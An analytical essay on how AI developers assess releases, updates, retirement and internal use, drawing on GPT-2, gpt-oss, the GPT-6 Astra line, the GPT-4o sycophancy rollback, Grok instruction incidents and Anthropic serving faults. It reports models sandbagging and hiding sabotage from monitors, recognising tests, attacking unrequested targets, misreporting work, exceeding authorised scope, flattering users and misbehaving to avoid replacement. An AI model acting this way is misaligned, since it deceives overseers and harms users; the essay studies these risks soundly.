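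Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to early 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that researchers disagreed partly because they examined different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions. For example, one study might show that a model gives out dangerous information, while its critics reply that a search engine does too. The research covered much weaker models than those of 2026, so these findings don't show that publishing a leading model today would add little risk.

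The analysis also has to count what people lose if the company keeps its weights private. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits of openness including innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. A developer may be able to provide some of these in other ways. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) evaluates other ways to pursue the aims of open release, alongside its risks and benefits. For instance, the invented company might let outside researchers study the weights on its own machines. That would help with transparency but do much less for a small firm that wanted to build a product without depending on the company.

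### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk has a serious weakness if every developer uses the latest models as its baseline. Suppose eight developers publish models in turn, and each release raises the expected yearly losses from fraud by 10% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little. After the eighth, the expected losses are 114% higher than at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10%. A developer's release can also raise the baseline that rivals use to justify their releases, which the developer can then cite to justify its next one.

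Defenders of marginal risk as a measure can reply that a developer controls only its own decision. If seven comparable models are already available for download, withholding the eighth won't remove them, and it would deprive honest users of a model while adding very little safety. A baseline fixed at an early date has the opposite fault of overstating what a release adds. OpenAI once defined its threshold for biological assistance by comparison with the tools of 2021, so a model could exceed the threshold even if it added nothing to what people could already download.

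The reply is right about the individual release but doesn't deal with the total risk. A developer could report both the change in risk from its own release and the change since a fixed date. The total might then prompt spending on defences or a joint limit, which one company can't impose on its competitors. The developer should also avoid treating all rival models as equally permanent. A rival can withdraw a hosted model if it proves dangerous, so that model's existence is a poor reason to publish weights, which nobody can withdraw.

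### GPT-2 in 2019

A moving baseline affected one of the best-known staged releases, that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

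OpenAI used the intervals to study the model with outside researchers, and described the work in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million version scored 6.72, and the full model scored only slightly higher, at 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

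In August, however, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own replica of the full model. After that, OpenAI could still delay releasing its own copy, but doing so would not delay public access to the ability it was worried about.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 doesn't establish that fears about the model were exaggerated or that staging works, although it is often cited as proof of one or the other. The lack of known misuse might mean that criminals had little use for the model, that the delay helped defenders, or that people who generated spam with it went undetected. OpenAI also didn't say how likely the harms were, which made its warning too vague to test. The staging did produce useful research, but every step was irreversible, and OpenAI had to predict the effects of each larger model from experience with smaller ones.

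### Retraining a model to find the worst case

OpenAI tested the danger more directly before its next release of language model weights, gpt-oss, a pair of models that it made available for anyone to download in August 2025. As Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a skilled and well-funded adversary could achieve after retraining the weights. A test of the model as released would have measured its refusals as well as its abilities, and an adversary could remove the refusals.

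The researchers retrained the model for biology and for cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. It generally performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was somewhat better than rival developers' open-weight models at some biological tasks, but did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

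The comparison with rival models measured marginal risk. The comparison with o3 complemented it by providing something closer to a fixed limit, because it related the model to a threshold that doesn't rise when a competitor publishes something stronger. A developer that compared its model only with rival models could accept more and more risk as those models became stronger.

"Worst case" overstates the result, though, because the study shows only the worst that OpenAI's researchers could produce in two areas with 2025 methods. The weights will still be available when people have better retraining methods and better tools to connect to the model. OpenAI was also testing its own product. The invented company could reduce both problems by leaving a generous margin below its limit and by hiring an outside team and paying it more if it succeeds in making the model dangerous.

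### GPT-6 Astra, released with restrictions

A developer that hosts its model can compromise between full release and none by giving different people different functions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

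Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

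OpenAI based its restrictions on this evidence. It first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such requests. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, says a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

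OpenAI used different evidence to decide that it could release the model at all. Its framework required it to guard against malicious users and against harmful actions by the model itself. On the first requirement, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also used separate filters, monitored high-risk accounts more closely and had a team investigate new tricks.

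OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The launch announcement gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same evaluation. In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

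Outsiders couldn't repeat these tests, which used the company's own tasks and scenarios. They also couldn't tell whether Astra behaved well because it respects limits or because it recognised the tests. Transformer, an AI news publication, noted how often the model recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does not rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour, and argues that even a model that wasn't faking could pass many of the published tests without being safe.

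OpenAI conceded part of this six days after the launch, when it revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already reported at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage.

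The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result than OpenAI when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra is better at hacking, so it may have completed more of the attacks it started without being more inclined to start them. The filters would also have been on for customers. Still, a reader who knew only about OpenAI's result of zero would have expected a much lower figure, which is a good reason to have more than one organisation design the tests.

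### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises the reasons OpenAI gave and the Wall Street Journal reported. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

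The stated reasons were about the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. A company that looked only at capability thresholds could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same restrictions as Astra.

The faults may have been linked to an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. The invented company would have the same problem with its email feature. An assistant that works harder to arrange a meeting might write to a colleague the user never meant to involve, then report only that it had booked the room.

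This decision was even harder to check than the release of Astra. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying "within scope and authorisation", and said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli supported the decision but said the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell by how much GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or whether Astra would have passed the same tests.

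The next release made these omissions more important. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update. According to the company's safety summary, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests.

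Problems with honest reporting were one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is odd that a released model did worse on part of this than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to an acceptable level, or it may have accepted more of it than it would have in September. Outsiders would need the pass mark and results for all three models on the same tests to find out which.

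Outside testers don't always settle such questions. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own results suggested very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. A third group, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model was holding back in some of the tests. The evaluators may also have measured different skills. Either way, a committee that had seen only one of these reports would have been too confident in it.

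### Comparing forecasts with what followed

Developers could make much of this disagreement testable by publishing forecasts before a release and outcomes afterwards. OpenAI's simulation with 54,000 tasks is nearly a forecast. If Astra receives half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation, it should receive about half as many in comparable work for customers. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, so it could publish the real rate after three months. For comparison, it would need to run the same monitor on a sample of Sol's work. Somebody outside the company should also read some of the conversations that the monitor didn't flag, because Astra can sometimes evade it.

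If the prediction held over several releases, people who want harms ruled out beforehand would have more reason to trust such simulations. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for small steps and close observation, and the case against publishing weights on the basis of similar tests.

The invented company could make forecasts about published weights too, even though it can't monitor their use. It might predict that over the next year, no retrained copy will persuade more than 80 in 1,000 volunteers to pay in its mock scam. Outside researchers could then try to produce a copy that does. If the forecast proved wrong, the company couldn't recall the model, but it would know to leave a wider margin next time.

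Judgements about a model's risk are harder to check when the company withholds the model, as OpenAI did in September and Anthropic did in November 2026, because nobody sees how it would have behaved in public. An independent evaluator could test the withheld model alongside a released one and publish the difference, which would at least show whether the company applied the same standard to both.

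The risk of a rare catastrophe is even harder to judge. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release will lead to a disaster, but the true chance is 1 in 50. Ten such releases would still pass without a disaster about 82% of the time, and the estimate would seem right. Developers can instead forecast earlier steps towards a disaster, such as how many hours a skilled team would need to get past the safeguards. An outside team can check that figure before the release.

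## When a change to a running system needs a new assessment

Developers keep changing the models they host, often with less scrutiny than they give a new one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, in the year before May 2025 (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Such updates often combine many smaller adjustments, and fully assessing every adjustment would have delayed improvements and repairs. If the invented company spent two weeks assessing a fix for its chest-pain fault, which harms 100 users a week, the fault would harm another 200 users in that time.

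A developer that assesses only new models can miss risks that arise after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections* that a series of small updates can add danger if nobody assesses them first. They also point out that people find ways to extend what a model can do long after its release, for instance by connecting it to tools.

When deciding whether a change needs a new assessment, it is more useful to consider what the change alters than how large it is. Even a small change can have a large effect on a system's behaviour. In May 2025, for example, one employee's edit to a chatbot's instructions made it bring up racial politics when people asked about baseball.

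### Seven kinds of change

A developer, its users or outside events can alter:

- the weights, through further training, which can shift answers on subjects that nobody meant to touch;
- the system instructions, which are standing text that the developer puts ahead of every conversation, and which take effect everywhere almost at once;
- the tools, such as the invented company's email connection;
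- the safeguards, such as filters and limits on use;
- the serving software, which sends each request to a machine and turns the model's calculations into words;
- the users, when new groups arrive or existing ones find new purposes;
- the world around the model, as attackers learn new methods and facts go out of date.

The way people use a system and the conditions it runs in can change without anyone scheduling it. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, a change no release committee had approved. Engineers use "drift" to mean that the conditions a model meets in use have gradually diverged from those it was trained for. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, compare fixing this to servicing a car. The developer monitors the model, sends it back for further development if its performance drops significantly,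 and then tests the repaired model against the same checklist. They add that a model can break again after a repair, so the inspections have to continue. Repeating the same checklist will catch a fault that returns, but will miss any fault the checklist doesn't cover.

Outside researchers have also tried to measure how hosted models change. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", without either really checking. The researchers had mistaken a change in the model's usual answer for a collapse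 in its ability.

A second result had the same weakness. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted this code as a failure because it no longer ran exactly as returned. The critics were right that the model hadn't lost its ability to program, but the change would have broken the product of a customer whose software ran the code unedited. A developer that retests only abilities can miss changes in behaviour that matter a great deal to users.

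### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The mistake OpenAI has explained most thoroughly was a change in a model's behaviour. In the last stage of training, the company has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

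OpenAI's April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each improvement had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

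OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained the problem simply as too much attention to short-term feedback. The later explanation, that the fault came from a combination of changes, is more worrying for anyone who wants to assess changes one by one, because separate tests could not have revealed the fault.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and it scored well. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also examined answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

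No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

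OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to launch despite a vague unease. It launched because the numbers from the trial users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system instructions to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

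ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a slower rollout would have exposed far fewer people to the fault. It might not have revealed the fault any sooner, because the A/B test was already a small trial and, like the invented company's ratings, measured only whether people liked the answers. A better check would have been to run the old model and the combined model on a fixed set of conversations in which somebody proposes a bad decision, and count how often each endorsed it.

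OpenAI changed its launch rules in several ways. It committed to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
- test for sycophancy before deployment;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes add an early trial for users who volunteer;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. (It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected few people to notice.)

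The first rule is the most important and the hardest to apply. If any tester can stop an update because it feels wrong, good updates will be held up too. The invented company could instead let a tester's unexplained concern delay a launch for two days while somebody designs a test for it. Two days would have been enough here, because a few dozen well-chosen conversations could probably have shown the problem the testers sensed.

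All of this comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but they do not show that the new rules work. OpenAI documented the fault and said that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health, but it did not report how many people, if any, the update hurt.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Changing a system's instructions requires no training, so it can be done much faster and with fewer people. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network X. Newsday (2025) reports that somebody changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For the rest of that day, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games, the renaming of a streaming service and a photograph from a dog show.

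xAI explained late on Thursday that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's review. It had blamed staff before. In February, after Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, a co-founder said the employee responsible hadn't absorbed the company's culture. Two such episodes in four months suggest a problem of access more than of culture, because one person could still alter a public service alone.

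A technical lock requiring a second person's approval could have prevented the May change. Without one, a program that compared the live instructions with the last approved text would have found the difference within minutes. Automatically asking Grok a few ordinary questions about sport after every edit would also have found it within minutes. xAI promised tighter review and said it would publish Grok's instructions. IT-Online lists a third measure, a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

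The next failure came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok accidentally added old, discarded instructions. These directed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Given an extremist post, Grok matched its tone, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

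xAI says it found the lines responsible by running experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions. Reporters had already noticed another possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a change to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts followed. The two explanations are compatible, and xAI's account doesn't settle how much the public change contributed.

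Publishing the approved instructions could not have exposed the old lines, because those lines reached the model by another route. Testing the complete text that the model receives, with hostile threads as well as polite ones, could have caught them. xAI described its tests mainly as a step before connecting a new model to Grok, and this update did not change the model.

The response was also slow. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but xAI did not disable the bot until the faulty update had been live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at around three in the afternoon. For some of that time, the bot kept posting while the company looked for the cause. xAI could have switched the bot off first, since few people depend on automatic replies on a social network.

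Grok's posts then caused a problem in xAI's next model, Grok 4. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation. Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found the joke about "MechaHitler". Tests run before the joke spread could not have revealed this problem. xAI fixed it by editing the instructions again.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

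People noticed Grok's posts within hours because they were public and outrageous. Faults in serving software can be much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse, although the company had not meant to change how the models answered.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads load among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected during this period. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had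 a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

Because the initial share was small, an average score could hide the fault. Suppose the right servers answer 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 80% (both figures are invented). With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall score falls from 90% to 89.92%, which nobody would notice. Even at the peak, it would be 88.4%. Testing each type of server separately would show a ten-point gap on the first day.

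The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. The model occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. A simple automatic check for characters from the wrong writing system could have caught much of the faulty output, and Anthropic has since added one.

The third was a repair that exposed another bug. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable word, so engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words.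 The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Engineers could have caught the bug by comparing the shortcut with an exact calculation under the conditions of real use. Anthropic later switched to the exact calculation after finding that it no longer slowed the service much.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The decline in quality didn't show up in these tests, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints began in early August but seemed no different from the usual ones, and when they rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected the increase with that day's change. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. It would be a mistake to drop those rules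 to make debugging easier, because they protect people. Anthropic instead chose to test quality continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating user reports.

The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took another two weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic documented worse answers but no injuries. A hospital or bank that had tested Claude in July would have had no reason to suspect that the service was different in August, because the model's name was the same.

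### When a European model report needs an update

The EU Code of Practice doesn't ask developers to reassess every change. Before a company that has signed its safety and security chapter puts a covered model on the market, it gives the EU's AI Office a model report, which explains why the company considers the systemic risks acceptable. It must update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined. The Code gives examples:

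- the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use it, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on the earlier tests.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It must also send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

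This covers most of the seven kinds of change, including those that no developer decides on, and the six-month rule would catch some slow drift. The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer is the first to judge whether that threshold is met. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, and Anthropic thought it was moving traffic between equivalent servers. The rule also concerns systemic risks, so even if it had applied in April 2025, it might not have covered an over-agreeable assistant unless somebody had classed the behaviour as large-scale manipulation.

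### Corrections after deployment

A trigger is of little use if the developer has no prepared response. O'Brien and colleagues adapt one from cybersecurity, where companies rehearse for intrusions. They describe four stages and place deciding and acting together in the third:

1. Prepare. The developer identifies threats, sets triggers, builds the tools to restrict a model, and names who can order their use.
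2. Monitor. It gathers information on how the model behaves and how people use it, and passes worrying cases to the people who can decide.
3. Decide and act. It chooses a correction, applies it, informs regulators and customers, and moves customers who depend on the model to a fallback.
4. Learn. It repairs the model, restores service, reviews what happened and changes its preparations.

The corrections range from mild to drastic. A developer can block particular users, limit how many answers the model gives per hour, remove a function, filter the model's output, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down entirely, which in extreme cases could include destroying it.

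The paper describes an invented incident that begins when a company loosens a safeguard. After a long period of safe use, the company lets customers send far more requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, where they used to run out of requests after a few minutes. Political operatives then use them to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of agents starts stealing trade secrets. When the company learns this from journalists, it restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It then takes several months to identify the culprits and add protections before raising the limit again.

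This example shows why a looser usage limit should get its own assessment, even though the model is the same. It also makes the plan look better than other cases might, because the company has already prepared a response for this situation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that developers may face more data than they can examine, that skilled attackers may evade monitoring, and that automated systems can fail faster than people can respond. Their scheme also requires control over access, so it doesn't work for models whose weights have been published.

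The paper describes stages for responding to catastrophes, but they suit ordinary faults too. In April 2025 OpenAI could monitor and act, but it was unprepared because it had no trigger for sycophancy. It corrected the fault with a rollback, which isn't one of the paper's five headings for corrections. Rollback is often better than any of them when an update caused the fault, because people keep a working service.

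### Customers who depend on a model

The harder a model is to withdraw, the longer a developer will hesitate. A business that builds a product on a model has usually written its instructions, tests and staff procedures around that model's behaviour. If the developer withdraws the model overnight, the business has to redo that work while its own customers wait. The developer may lose revenue and face legal claims, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that don't.

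Rollback can be disruptive for the same reason. In the first week, most of the hypothetical company's customers would barely notice a return to the old version. After three months, many would have adapted to the new one, and restoring the old version would break their products a second time. The company should therefore monitor most closely early on, while a rollback would still disrupt few customers.

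O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing for this in advance with contracts that let the developer restrict a model and with agreed fallbacks. They also suggest approving safety-critical customers beforehand so that a restriction doesn't cut them off. This exemption is sensible when the danger is misuse by other people. It would be a bad idea when the model itself gives wrong answers, because an emergency service should then be the first customer to lose access.

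### Retiring a model

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it learned how dependent individual users could be on a model. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no transition period, although developers could still use the old models through OpenAI's API. After a day of complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it, and he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

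On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be 700,000 people, based on Willison's figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users the previous August, but OpenAI didn't publish the total behind its percentage.

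Fifteen days is not much notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. OpenAI has since made this arrangement more regular. Under *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations whose work relies on an older model get a limited period to switch.

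The evidence of harm on both sides is uneven. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Such posts show that people felt a loss, but not that withdrawing the model made anyone ill.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. This admission documents a fault in the model, but not an injury to a particular person. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The OECD entry, whose summary is machine-written, also attributes GPT-4o's retirement to the lawsuits, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

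If the allegations are even partly right, the people most at risk from keeping GPT-4o available may also have been those most at risk from losing it suddenly. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, made a similar point about people who rely on a model for life advice. A developer could close the old model to new users first, give existing users several months, and tell them where to find human help. Retiring the model quickly would matter more if the developer had good evidence that it was still causing serious harm.

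Retiring a model also removes options if the developer deletes it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, possible concerns about the models' welfare, and tests in which some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

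Preserving a model's weights costs little and lets a company study an old fault or bring the model back. It doesn't replace a transition period, because a stored model needs servers before anyone can use it and so can't immediately help a customer whose product has stopped working.

### Matching the assessment to the change

The incidents suggest that every deliberate change needs a short assessment and a few need a full one. The short assessment can be a fixed set of ordinary and high-risk conversations, run automatically on the complete service. This takes minutes and could have caught the May change to Grok. Further training, new tools and looser safeguards should get the full assessment, with tests chosen for whatever the change might affect. A developer can release an urgent repair after only the short assessment if the repair can be reversed and the developer completes the full assessment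 within days.

The following table combines the incidents and proposals above. It is not a published standard, and a developer would need to fill in its own numbers before each change.

| What changes | When to reassess | When to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before every update, testing all the adjustments together | The new version gives more harmful answers than the old one by an agreed margin |
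| System instructions | After every edit, using the full text the model receives | The live text differs from the approved text, or odd topics appear in unrelated answers |
| Tools | Before adding a tool or widening its permissions | The assistant acts outside a user's request; disconnect the tool first |
| Safeguards | Before loosening one, and within days of an emergency tightening | Misuse rises after a limit is loosened |
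| Serving software | After any change to routing, chips or word selection, on each type of server | One type of server does clearly worse than the others |
| Users | When a new group or sensitive use passes an agreed share of conversations | Rollback rarely helps; restrict the use or add a safeguard |
| The world | On a fixed date, and after a new attack or an incident in a similar model | Only if the older version lacks the weakness; otherwise restrict access |
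| Retirement | Before announcing a date, after finding out who depends on the model | The replacement fails, or critical customers cannot move safely in time |

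## Whether internal use should be assessed like a release

Internal deployment of a model, which includes use in research and testing, can cause harm before a release committee has met. Rules for AI have mostly been written on the assumption that a model becomes risky when people outside the company can use it. Before then, the only users are staff, who are few, trained and easy to find. The assumption was reasonable when staff mainly typed questions into a new model and read the answers, but it fits less well now that they let models run code for hours, search internal files and help build the next model.

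*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies will use the most advanced systems internally first, and that this use appears to be ungoverned. It warns that a company could use a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) in its own research and lose control of what it builds. It also warns that a few people inside a company could use AI to gain a great deal of power without anyone outside knowing.

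A company may finish a model long before releasing it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model during those four months. A model's influence on its successors also begins inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

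Suppose 200 engineers at the invented company each give the new model 50 coding tasks a day, or 50,000 in total over a five-day week. If the model exceeds its permissions in one task in 10,000, it will do so about five times a week. Most cases would be trivial, such as tidying a file that nobody asked it to touch. But if the engineers let it edit the code that puts new versions into service, one bad edit could reach 10 million users, even though the release committee had not approved anything.

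There are also good reasons to treat internal use more leniently. A fault that harms 100 of the company's 10 million users each week would, at the same rate, take almost ten years to harm one of its 200 engineers. The company can log everything its staff do with the model and can switch it off without breaking a customer's product. It also has to run the model to collect the evidence for a full release assessment, so it can't finish that assessment before anyone uses the model.

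These arguments are convincing for bad advice and misuse by customers, which grow with the number of users, but much weaker for harm that depends on what the model can access. A company can account for both kinds of harm by widening internal access in steps, starting with a few testers in a sealed environment and connecting the model to important systems last.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act applies mainly when a developer puts a model on the market or into service. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts a developer's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes most of the code for a public assistant is "essential" to it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out several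 readings under which the Act covers internal deployment, then tests them against the research exemptions. The EU's Code of Practice includes internal use in its definition of use, but its model report is due only before the model reaches the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments. However, the law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer might comply without considering whether one of its tests could lead to a break-in at another company.

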